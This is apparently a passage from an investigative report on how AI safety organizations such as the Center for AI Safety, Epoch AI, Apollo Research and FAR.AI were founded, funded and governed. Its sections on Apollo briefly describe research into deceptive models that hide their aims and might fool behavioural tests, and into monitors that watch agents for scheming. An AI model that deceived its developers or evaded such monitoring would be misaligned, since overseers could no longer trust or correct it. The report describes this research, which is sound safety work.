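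Hendrycks's doctoral funding is better evidence of a tie. An Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship supported his research, as did a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest donor, therefore funded him before he had an organization. This counts as a link through earlier work whatever he believed, though he did not depend on that donor alone, since he also had the government fellowship.

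Much less is known about Zhang. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, which summarizes the center's first tax filing, lists him as an unpaid co-founder. He also co-wrote *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (2022) with Edson and Hendrycks. Neither source covers his earlier career or his views on effective altruism, so it is unclear how much the movement influenced his decision to start the center.

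The center has been a charity in its own right since April 2022, and its main donors name it directly as the recipient in their records, so it seems to have had no fiscal sponsor. There is also no sign of an incubator. In its first year, it had five employees, and Hendrycks earned $119,465 as president. Cause IQ lists officers but does not identify the directors, so the first board is unknown.

Much of the center's early work was running events for other researchers. Its workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, drew over 140 papers. It also ran a competition to detect "trojans", which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, and 70 teams submitted more than 1,200 entries.

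### Open Philanthropy's grants and exit

Open Philanthropy made four grants to the center in less than a year:

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | General support | $5,160,000 |
| February 2023 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and competition prizes | $1,433,000 |
| April 2023 | General support | $4,025,729 |
| October 2023 | General support, as an exit grant | $1,866,559 |

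Open Philanthropy's grants add up to $12,485,288. Its *Center for AI Safety* records the first, which came in the month that FTX collapsed. FTX had also given the center $6.5 million. It must have done so earlier that year, so it was probably the center's first large donor.

Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* describes the February 2023 grant, which paid for projects that had already begun. The philosophy fellowship ran from January to August 2023 and gave doctoral students and recent graduates $60,000 each, along with student fees and help with housing. The prizes were for competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. The dates are consistent with a donor replacing FTX's money, but Open Philanthropy did not describe the grant that way.

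Open Philanthropy called its last grant to the center an "exit grant" that would provide about a year of operational support. It gave no reason for ending its support. The decision was probably fairly recent, because six months earlier Open Philanthropy had given the center over $4 million without calling that grant final.

Several events between the two grants might have worried a funder, but the only evidence that any of them did is the timing. The center published its statement on extinction risk in May. In July, Hendrycks became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI and publicly distanced himself from effective altruism. The center was also setting up a separate body to lobby for legislation. The center's links to FTX might also have played a part, though they had not stopped Open Philanthropy from making the grants of February and April 2023, after FTX had collapsed.

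### Whether over 90% came from Open Philanthropy

In July 2023, VentureBeat reported that the center received over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy. VentureBeat did not give a source for this figure or the period it covered.

By then Open Philanthropy had awarded the center three grants totaling $10,618,729. That would be more than 90% of the total only if all other donors together had given less than about $1.18 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $22,000 in the first half of 2023. But Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a list of grants drawn from donors' tax filings, shows $1,455,200 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation at some point that year. If all of it arrived before the article appeared, Open Philanthropy's share was about 88%.

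The claim was therefore close to the truth if FTX's $6.5 million is excluded. Including that money lowers Open Philanthropy's share of all the funding the center had received since its founding to 62% or less.

The center's 2022 tax filing does not settle the matter. Cause IQ puts contributions that year at $6,658,500, too little to include both the FTX grant and Open Philanthropy's first grant in full. If the center counted Open Philanthropy's grant when it was awarded, that grant made up about 77% of 2022 contributions. But Grantable dates the payment to 2023, and if the center recorded the grant that year, FTX may have supplied almost all of the center's first-year income.

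### Who paid after the exit

The center did not shrink after Open Philanthropy left. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, an automatically generated profile, lists the center's 2024 revenue as $10.2 million and its budget as $7.2 million. No single donor supplied half of the revenue. The exit grant would have covered about a quarter of that budget, so either the center grew quickly or "operational support" meant only part of its spending.

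Jaan Tallinn is the largest replacement donor on record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these grants from him to the center and to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, its lobbying arm:

| Funding round | Center | Action Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $931,000 | $420,000 |
| 2024 | $2,446,000 | $2,621,000 |
| 2025 | $289,000 | $772,000 |
| 2026 | $492,000 | None listed |

The center's 2026 figure is the sum of the $135,000 and $357,000 in its entry. Tallinn gave the two organizations just over $5 million in 2024, the first full year after the exit grant, but his support then fell sharply. The 2024 total included $300,000 for research relevant to the US agency that controls exports of advanced technology.

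Tallinn's donations can be listed under other funders' names. Cause IQ lists a $909,000 grant to the center from Founders Pledge, the exact amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in the second half of 2023. The two entries almost certainly describe the same money, so adding them together would count it twice.

The other donors that Grantable lists for 2024 gave about $2.3 million in total. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $1,050,540 of this, but it administers accounts for many individual donors, so readers cannot tell from its name who decided to give. Georgetown University passed on $360,869 as a subaward from a grant it had received. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research. Manifold for Charity, the legal entity behind the funding platform Manifund, gave $190,000 for work on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models.

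Even if none of this overlaps with Tallinn's grants, the identified donors account for less than half of the center's 2024 revenue. Some of the rest may be the exit grant, which is missing from Grantable's list. Impala also lists Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, as a donor to the center in 2025. The exit may not have been final, or an old payment may have reached the database late.

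The center also found support further from the movement. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, backed a competition offering $250,000 in prizes for new safety tests. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes Hendrycks as a 2023 fellow of its programme for early-career researchers, so the relationship began before or around the time Open Philanthropy left.

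After the center lost its main funder in late 2023, its income came from more sources. The loss didn't change its founding lineage, which rests on who trained Hendrycks and who paid for the center's first year. The center also stayed closer to its old network than the word "exit" suggests, because Tallinn was one of the field's earliest donors.

### The statement on extinction risk

The center published its one-sentence statement in May 2023, asking the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 prominent academics and business leaders signed it, according to Time, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

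Some AI researchers objected that the center and its allies were diverting attention from other harms. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told VentureBeat that the discussion of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room" and that effective altruism was driving the discussion. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that people often reported existential threats as fact, and that repetition made the idea seem normal.

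Cho's second point is partly right about the center. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest donor, had given it $4 million for general support a month before it published the statement. But recipients of general support choose their own projects, and there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for this one. The signatures are poor evidence for or against the role of networks, because the statement is one sentence with no argument, and people with very different reasons for worrying about AI could all sign it.

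### The Action Fund and SB 1047

The Action Fund is a separate organization registered under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. This status lets it campaign for legislation freely, whereas American charities may do only limited lobbying, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. The fund had two employees at the end of 2023, according to Intellispect, a database of nonprofits.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a review of the year, gives a later starting date, stating that the center launched the Action Fund in 2024. The fund probably existed on paper in 2023 and began its public work the next year. The two organizations held a formal launch in Washington in July 2024, where a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman spoke and Hendrycks appeared on a panel with Tallinn.

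Tallinn also funded the Action Fund, which probably depended on him more heavily than the center did. Cause IQ lists the Action Fund's revenue as $718,870 in 2023, and Siviq, another database, lists it as $3,577,153 in 2024. If his grants arrived in the year of each funding round, they made up about 58% of revenue in 2023 and 73% in 2024.

The Action Fund's best-known campaign was for SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Action Fund was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill and often help draft it. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, took it through the legislature. It passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

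The Center for AI Safety described the bill's supporters as a broad coalition, and they do extend far beyond effective altruism. They include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the National Organization for Women and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. The center also counted 77% of California voters as supporters. That figure presumably comes from a poll, and answers about an unfamiliar bill depend a good deal on how the pollster describes it. A union's support for the bill is also not evidence about the Action Fund's origins.

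The Action Fund had more success in Washington, by the center's account. It helped organize a letter in which more than 80 technology organizations asked Congress to fully fund the AI work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government. It also organized a bipartisan letter from members of Congress, and the center credits the Action Fund with helping to win $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. Other groups wanted the same funding, so it is hard to tell how much difference the Action Fund made.

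The organization moved away from its origins with its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. *Action Fund Team* lists Varun Krovi as executive director. He had been a chief of staff in Congress and had worked on NIST's guidelines for managing AI risks and on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. His published biography mentions no job at an effective altruist organization. However, the fund's 2023 tax filing still listed Hendrycks, the center's founder, as president, which gave him formal authority over both organizations.

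The Action Fund's description of its purpose has changed too. In its 2024 filing, it said it promoted policies to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, the phrase the center uses for its own mission. It now says it works to maintain US leadership in AI and protect the country from AI-related national security threats. The change may reflect a new audience more than new beliefs. At the end of 2024, the center wrote that it looked forward to working with the incoming Trump administration, and officials there were more likely to listen to an argument about national security.

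### xAI and Scale AI

In 2021, while still a doctoral student, Hendrycks predicted that Musk would return to building AI in 2023. When reports of Musk's plans appeared, the center warned in its newsletter that a new company would increase competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee at xAI, to ask how the company would handle safety, and the conversation led to a job as an adviser. He told Time that he stood by the warning, but expected xAI to become a leading company anyway and preferred to help make its systems safe.

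Hendrycks said he did not meet Musk until late in the interviews, so it is unlikely that he got the position through friendship or that the two had worked together on the May statement. However, VentureBeat reported that Musk had helped persuade AI leaders to sign the statement.

Hendrycks takes a salary of $1 a year from xAI and holds no shares in it, to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) still listed him as the company's safety adviser in April 2025. YesPress, a profile website, reports that he also advises Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, for another $1 a year. YesPress is not a strong source, so the terms of that role are less certain.

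The token salaries remove the most obvious conflict of interest, that a safety nonprofit's director would earn more if an AI company did well, but not every conflict. The center makes tests that others use to judge xAI's competitors. By its own account, the American and British AI safety institutes relied on its HarmBench test when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The Action Fund also lobbies for rules that would apply to xAI and its rivals. Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan, an AI security company, raised a more direct question about his financial interests.

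## Epoch AI and its incubation at Rethink Priorities

Epoch AI collects data on AI models, chips and data centres, tests what new models can do, and forecasts how fast AI will develop. Unlike the Center for AI Safety, it has kept Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as by far its largest donor since 2022.

### The founding team

Epoch grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine learning models in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Their 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, examined how much computing power developers had used to train more than 100 models. After its success, the volunteers founded Epoch that April to expand the work.

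In its launch announcement, Epoch AI names seven founders:

| Founder | Role at Epoch | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaime Sevilla | Director | Mathematics and computer science |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director | MIT's Future Tech Lab; strategy at Metaculus, a forecasting website; consulting for the UK government; Future of Humanity Institute |
| Lennart Heim | Strategy specialist | Researcher at RAND, his main job |
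| Pablo Villalobos | Staff researcher | Mathematics and computer science; software engineering |
| Edu Roldán | Senior software engineer | Software development |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Research fellow | No earlier post given |
| Anson Ho | Staff researcher | Physics degree from the University of St Andrews |

Epoch has edited the announcement since 2022, so Heim may have joined RAND after the launch. Only Besiroglu's biography lists earlier employers. Of these, the Future of Humanity Institute is the closest to effective altruism.

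Epoch had ties to Open Philanthropy, its first donor. Tom Davidson, who worked there, advised the new group, and one of Epoch's first publications explained a forecasting model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, also advised Epoch.

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a first grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022, part of the funder's work on risks from advanced AI. In early 2023, Epoch had 13 staff (nine full-time equivalents) and reported no other funding. Open Philanthropy was therefore almost certainly its first funder, unless someone had supported the volunteers without disclosing it.

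### What Rethink Priorities supplied

Rethink Priorities, Epoch's fiscal sponsor, was founded in 2018 and studies animal welfare, global health and catastrophic risks. It grew from one or two employees to nearly 50 in four years and considered administration one of its strengths. In 2022 it started a Special Projects programme to offer administrative support to "promising EA initiatives", particularly longtermist ones, and it named Epoch among the first projects.

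The programme's staff handle a project's money and employ its workers, and they can also arrange visas, run hiring rounds, help with grant applications and organize events. Sevilla credited them with freeing "hundreds of hours" and wrote that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring without them. Rethink Priorities published this testimonial on its own website, but it had been helping Epoch to fill several research posts.

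New projects usually pay a fee of at least 14%, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. At 14%, the fee on Epoch's first grant would have been about $274,000, but the amount Epoch actually paid is unknown.

It is debatable whether Rethink Priorities incubated Epoch. The charity used the word "incubated" for projects that its own staff were helping to start, such as a retreat on AI strategy, but described Epoch as a project it had "helped to launch" and continued to sponsor. The volunteers behind Epoch already had a research programme and a successful paper, so Rethink Priorities seems not to have supplied the idea or chosen the founders, though it did much of an incubator's practical work.

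Rethink Priorities promised the founders of the projects it sponsored that they would keep their autonomy and make the decisions. But its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) explains that some projects grant it "variance power", meaning that it legally owns their money and has the final say over how they use it. Rethink Priorities includes those projects in its own accounts. Epoch's money appears in those accounts, so Rethink Priorities probably had this power over Epoch, though there is no sign that it ever overruled Epoch's founders.

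### How Epoch became independent

Epoch AI (2026) dates its spin-out to early 2025, when it began operating as an independent charity with its own board. The new corporation existed in 2024, but most of the work still took place at Rethink Priorities. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces the corporation's first tax filing, which lists $84,231 in spending for 2024, compared with about $3 million for Epoch as a whole that year.

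The corporation's 2024 income was $180,010, made up of $100,000 for services and $80,010 in donations. Nearly all the donations probably came from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that gave Epoch $80,000 that September.

Rethink Priorities then had to transfer the rest of Epoch's money. Grantable lists a $3.1 million grant from the charity to the new corporation in 2024. The charity's accounts show $3,103,764 in grants promised but not yet paid at the end of that year, almost certainly the same money. It was also holding $1,364,883 for Epoch, so it still had nearly $4.5 million to transfer.

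The first filing lists four unpaid officers: Besiroglu as president, Davidson as vice-president, Sevilla as treasurer and María de la Lama as secretary. De la Lama had worked on Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team. The new charity's officers therefore included two of its founders and one person each from its sponsor and its first funder.

By January 2026, Cotra had joined the board, and Besiroglu was no longer on it. By then Cotra was also on the staff of METR, which was paying Epoch to develop a test of AI software engineering.

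### How much comes from one donor

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. It puts all nine grants from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving under the new name:

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | General support | $1,960,000 |
| February 2023 | "Worldview investigations" about AI | $188,558 |
| April 2023 | General support | $6,922,565 |
| April 2024 | General support | $4,132,488 |
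| March 2025 | Improvements to the FrontierMath test | $70,000 |
| April 2025 | General support | $8,500,000 |
| March 2026 | Public tracker of data centres | $2,740,000 |
| July 2026 | Computing budget | $600,000 |
| October 2026 | General support | $22,732,096 |
| Total | | $47,845,707 |

The other donations with a stated amount total $2,211,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in two grants, and Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 separately. The rest came from Likith Govindaiah ($400,000), Leopold Aschenbrenner ($200,000), Sentinel Bio ($165,000 in two donations), Girish Sastry ($100,000) and Carl Shulman ($100,000).

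The total is therefore $50,056,707, of which Coefficient gave 95.6%. Nearly half of Coefficient's money came from the October 2026 grant, which is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. Without any of the October donations, Coefficient's share would be 93.5%.

At the end of 2024, Epoch wanted to find new funders and "diversify our support base", and it had some success. Coefficient had supplied 98.7% of the listed money up to then, but only 88.3% of what Epoch received from January 2025 to September 2026. The October grant then reversed much of that decline.

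Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the $4,132,488 grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does. Epoch's date fits its annual totals better. If the grant were counted in 2025, the donations listed for that year would total $14.1 million, more than the $10.3 million Epoch reported raising from donors and clients combined.

The 95.6% figure also slightly understates Epoch's dependence on money from Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, because he was a joint source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 support. Even if he had paid for all $646,000, the share would rise only to 97%.

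The calculation omits donations under $70,000 and a December 2025 gift from Schmidt Sciences, which Epoch lists without an amount. It also omits contract income, which makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* says the organization raised $7 million that year, but the listed donations for 2024 total only $4.2 million. Clients probably paid much of the remaining $2.8 million. If so, Coefficient supplied about 59% of everything Epoch raised in 2024, and about 83% in 2025.

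### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch's clients include the UK government, the investment firm Bridgewater and several of the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI commissioned Epoch's best-known product, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch prepared with more than 70 mathematicians. OpenAI then used the test to promote its o3 model, claiming that o3 could solve 25% of the problems.

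Epoch had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla called this a mistake and conceded that people had less confidence in OpenAI's results because no other AI company had access to the problems. He promised to tell all future contributors who was paying, to name the funders whenever Epoch released a test, and to keep ownership of future tests so that every company could have equal access.

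The disclosure came too late for mathematicians who might have refused to help OpenAI. Epoch and OpenAI have continued to work together, and in 2026 OpenAI paid Epoch to audit FrontierMath's data.

### The Mechanize dispute

In spring 2025, Besiroglu left Epoch with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI systems could learn to do people's jobs, along with tests and training data for the same purpose. Sevilla later wrote that Besiroglu had left with three other employees, so one more person may have gone with them.

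Many effective altruists were dismayed. Some feared that Mechanize would speed up the race to build superhuman AI before anyone knew how to control it. Others felt that donors worried about AI risk had paid to develop the skills of people who were now adding to that risk. Critics also disliked that Epoch publicly wished the departing staff well, which they read as an endorsement. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, asked whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's tests. Sevilla later answered that Epoch might negotiate a fair price with former staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

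One critic asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations or pass them on to other charities. In early 2023 Epoch had sought $6.07 million to cover its work until September 2025, and some donors might have refused if they had known how its staff's views would develop. But Open Philanthropy had given nearly all of Epoch's money, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked for any back.

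Epoch's defenders replied that it had never been a safety organization. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had publicly criticized the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, so their funders could have asked about their views. Some also doubted that one start-up would make much difference, because large companies were already trying to automate work.

Donors worried about AI safety had good reason to expect some sympathy from Epoch, but it had not promised to slow AI down. Its stated mission in 2022 was to work out when and how AI might transform society, not to make AI safe. But it also aimed to inform the strategy of grantmakers and safety researchers, and it advertised for staff and donations on the EA Forum. Soon after the launch, an Epoch employee told a worried reader on the forum that the group had dropped projects or removed information in at least three cases, partly to avoid drawing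 attention to certain topics. The employee also thought the AI safety community had become too cautious about publishing.

#### Sevilla's views

The argument soon turned to Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch. He said he had co-founded it to gather evidence about AI and its risks but had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. He worried about AI concentrating power and gradually leaving people with less control over their lives, but not much about a violent AI takeover. On balance, he wanted AI to develop faster.

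Sevilla's appeal to self-interest upset people more than his conclusion did. He wrote that he "selfishly" wanted himself, his friends and his family to benefit, and that a ten-year delay could matter a great deal to his older relatives' health. He said he would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He added that he did not think people actually faced this choice.

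Some critics objected that effective altruists are supposed to weigh everyone's welfare equally. One compared Sevilla to a politician, who may favour his mother at home but not when voting on a law. Others replied that most effective altruists also care more about their own families, and that nobody would have complained if Sevilla had cited his family as a reason to slow AI down. The second reply seems right about much of the criticism, but it doesn't address the objection that powerful AI arriving early might help old people now at the expense of those who would live with its consequences for longer.

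Sevilla said that his opinions were not Epoch's, and in June 2025 he called the organization "decidedly neutral" on whether progress in AI would be good for the world. Epoch takes on projects that could speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose is to improve public understanding. It makes no policy recommendations, but its staff may express their own opinions. Keeping its official positions neutral does not make the effects of its work neutral, and Epoch accepts that some of its research may help companies build better models.

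Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor companies, as part of a wider portfolio. Epoch says the investments would give it more money in situations where its work matters most. They also give it a financial interest in the industry it studies.

The founders' later careers suggest that shared origins do not determine people's opinions. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu belonged to the same founding team, with the same sponsor and first donor, but Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, and Besiroglu left to automate work. Sevilla is perhaps a better example, because he reports changing his mind while running an organization that depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Barnett and Erdil are weaker evidence, because they may have held their views before they joined.

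Coefficient Giving kept funding Epoch after the dispute, giving it $26.1 million in 2026, more than in all the earlier years combined. It had a practical reason to continue. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its AI governance work, told Epoch that Coefficient often used figures from Epoch's reports in its own forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive.

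## Apollo Research and FAR.AI

Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's seven founders, launched Apollo Research in London in 2023, less than a year after FAR.AI started work in July 2022. Both organizations test AI models for dangerous behaviour and got much of their early money from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI is still a charity, but Apollo became a public benefit corporation in January 2026 and now has investors.

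### Apollo's starting team

Hobbhahn wrote on the funding platform Manifund that he did a doctorate in machine learning before Apollo. He also went through SERI MATS, which trains people new to alignment research under a mentor. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI research fellow who later worked at Anthropic.

Apollo Research's announcement on the EA Forum listed eight "starting members" without distinguishing founders from first employees. Lee Sharkey was vice-president and led research and strategy. Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, had more than 15 years' experience helping start-ups grow. The list does not include earlier employers for Sharkey or the five other researchers and engineers, so their ties to other organizations are unclear. Apollo said it started with such a large team partly because many of the eight had worked together before. One of them, Beren Millidge,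 soon left for another job.

Sharkey was already known as a researcher. Tristan Hume, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that published research by Hobbhahn and Sharkey had contributed significantly to Anthropic's work on dictionary learning. This technique splits a model's internal activity into parts people can understand.

Apollo concentrated on deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but hides different ones. It planned to test how models behave and study their internal workings. Because deception is hard to test for directly, Apollo would often test whether a model had the ingredients for it, such as goals, the ability to plan how to reach them, and an understanding of its own situation. Apollo compared this to finding that someone has enough uranium for an atomic bomb but cannot build one. It expected sufficiently capable models to fool every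 behavioural test, so it would eventually need the labs to give it access to their models' internals. At the time, ARC Evals, which later became METR, was testing a broader range of abilities, mostly with behavioural tools.

### Who paid for Apollo's first year

Apollo at first declined to publish a detailed list of its funders. After a question from Austin Chen of Manifund, it got permission from its largest funders to disclose their amounts. Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a fundraising page from summer 2023, reports starter funding of about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and less than $200,000 from others.

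The donors' records agree with these figures. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records $1,535,480 in June 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a "speculation grant" of $490,000, an advance it pays before its assessors finish. The two donors therefore supplied at least 90% of the startup money. It is unclear which paid first.

The money could support the existing team for about a year, but Apollo wanted to hire and estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. It pointed out that Redwood had started with $10 million, and that Apollo's salaries were a tenth to half of those at the leading labs. Through Manifund, Apollo asked for about $600,000 to hire three more researchers or engineers.

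Manifund lets selected people, called regrantors, award grants from a budget. Hume gave Apollo $200,000 and Hubinger gave $100,000, amounts they had agreed on together. Manifund lists both men as Anthropic staff, so two Anthropic employees directed $300,000 to an organization that would later test the company's models. METR's present rule against gifts made "at the direction of" frontier lab employees would seem to forbid a grant like this. Hubinger disclosed that he had mentored Hobbhahn, but neither he nor Hume mentioned his employer as a conflict of interest.

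Hubinger's two main reservations were that Apollo might grow too fast and that a small organization might not get access to the best models. Access turned out to be less of a problem than he feared. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, and the Foresight Institute's profile *Marius Hobbhahn* lists later work on models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Open Philanthropy gave Apollo another $2,178,700 in May 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support*. Apollo also received money from the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies helped set up. The Frontier Model Forum lists that grant as support for "black box" monitors, which check an AI agent's behaviour for scheming without examining the model's internals.

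### How Apollo became a company

Apollo, like Epoch, began as a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities. It planned to leave after six to twelve months but stayed for about two and a half years. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation.

The new company had to acquire the nonprofit's work, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer and bought it at that price. Apollo did not publish the price or name the firm, and it described the seller only as "the non-profit entity". Rethink Priorities may have been the legal owner, since Apollo had been its sponsored project. If so, a body that Apollo's managers did not control could have checked the terms.

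Apollo then raised a seed round, the first large sale of shares in a young company, to pay for a product team that would build tools to make AI agents safer to use. The investment firm 50Y led the round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo reported that investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but did not disclose how much it raised or what share of the company it sold.

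Apollo's board has three seats. Apollo reserved the third, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders. Their mandate allows them to put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit.

A mission director can vote against a profitable plan, but the other two directors can outvote him. Two of six seats would still be a minority. Apollo did not mention a veto or explain who appoints and removes mission directors. Unless its charter gives Kokotajlo powers that Apollo has not announced, his position is useful mainly because he can see what the company is doing and object. He also shares a donor with Apollo, because Tallinn gave the AI Futures Project $1,305,000 in the Survival and Flourishing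 Fund's 2026 round. They belong to the same small group of grantees, though this doesn't make him dependent on Apollo.

Apollo promised that the nonprofit's remaining money would go towards the original mission, for example by supporting other people's research on evaluations and scheming, rather than simply passing to the company. It had not yet decided whether or how the nonprofit would continue.

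#### Whether the investors have ties to effective altruism

Apollo published the investors' names but nothing about their history, so its announcement doesn't show whether they have ties to effective altruism. It described them as people who "understand and support our mission". In 2023 it had promised to look for investors who shared its goals for AI safety. Many people outside effective altruism share those goals, and an investor may simply expect the market for safety tools to grow.

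Even an investor with strong ties to the movement would have little influence with a tiny stake, and Apollo has not disclosed how much each investor holds. In any case, the investors arrived too late to take part in the founding.

### Objections to the conversion

Apollo itself had made much of the case against a for-profit company in its launch post. It suggested that it could sell audits, tools for studying models' internals, or "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but thought that maximizing profit from these services would create "obvious perverse incentives". It was unsure whether a for-profit company could be fully compatible with reducing catastrophic risks, and wrote that ideally philanthropic or public money would pay for everything.

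The incentive problem is more serious now that Apollo has a product. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* advertises Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents and tries to catch dangerous actions before they cause harm. Its first target customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, which could include labs whose models Apollo evaluates. A lab that disliked an evaluation could then withdraw both its cooperation and its business, so Apollo would have a financial reason to avoid offending it.

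Apollo's answer is to separate the product team from research, reserve board seats for mission directors and keep using some philanthropic money for research and governance work. These measures help, but Apollo can still evaluate its own customers. A ban on selling to labs it evaluates would be a stronger protection, though it would exclude some of the customers Apollo most wants.

A second objection is that donors paid for research that private shareholders now own. An American charity must not transfer its assets to insiders for less than they are worth, and Apollo points to the outside valuation in response. That is a reasonable reply, but outsiders cannot check whether the price was fair. Besides intellectual property, donors had funded a team while it built a reputation and working relationships with the labs, and it is unclear whether the valuation included either.

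The AI Safety Fund's grant shows how hard it can be to separate grant-funded research from commercial products. The grant paid for research on monitoring agents, which is close to what Watcher does. There is no evidence that Watcher uses results from that research. If it does, donors may be pleased, because a tool that companies use could prevent more harm than a paper, but the profits would go to shareholders.

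Apollo said publicly that it might not remain a nonprofit, so donors can't fairly complain that it hid its intentions. When a reader of the launch post asked why Apollo had chosen to be a nonprofit, given that auditing might be very lucrative, Apollo replied that it had not decided. In its Manifund appeal, Apollo said it planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year. Marcus Abramovitch, a self-described effective altruist who ran a cryptocurrency fund, supported the appeal but wrote that he would prefer Apollo to be a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy made its $2.18 million grant after these exchanges, so it could have objected or attached conditions. Apollo also says that it was open with foundations throughout about a possible conversion.

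Apollo's reasons for converting changed. In 2023 it said the decision would depend partly on whether philanthropists could supply enough money. In 2026 it put more emphasis on demand, arguing that the market for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to serve it at scale. Six days before Apollo's 2026 announcement, FAR.AI had reported raising more than $30 million as a charity, which shows that a research organization in the same field could still grow on donations. But FAR.AI raised that money mainly for research, training and events, and donors would have been less likely to pay for a commercial product and the staff to sell it.

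### Adam Gleave and the Fund for Alignment Research

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins co-founded FAR.AI. Gleave is chief executive and Berzins is president. It is unclear where Berzins worked before.

Gleave took two computer science degrees at Cambridge, in 2015 and 2016, and finished a doctorate in AI at Berkeley in 2022 under Stuart Russell. During the doctorate he was a member of CHAI, Russell's centre, and held an Open Philanthropy fellowship, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. Open Philanthropy had also paid for much of CHAI before Gleave had an organization of his own. He had also worked at DeepMind with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving.

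Gleave also had experience of awarding grants, as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund from 2020 to 2022. The grant report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covers $982,469 that the fund gave to 18 recipients and lists Gleave and Hubinger among its five authors. Gleave, who later led FAR.AI, was therefore on the same small team as Hubinger, who later backed Apollo.

FAR.AI started as the Fund for Alignment Research. In the second half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $524,000 grant from Tallinn to the organization under that name. This may have been FAR.AI's first grant. The grant record lists FAR AI, Inc. as the receiving charity, so the organization seems not to have needed a fiscal sponsor by then. Its first board is unknown. Gleave now sits on several other boards, including METR's.

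In the first half of 2023, the same donor gave FAR.AI two much larger grants, of $2,028,000 and $1,063,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names Kokotajlo, now Apollo's mission director, as one of the six people who assessed applications in that round, but does not show how he rated FAR.AI.

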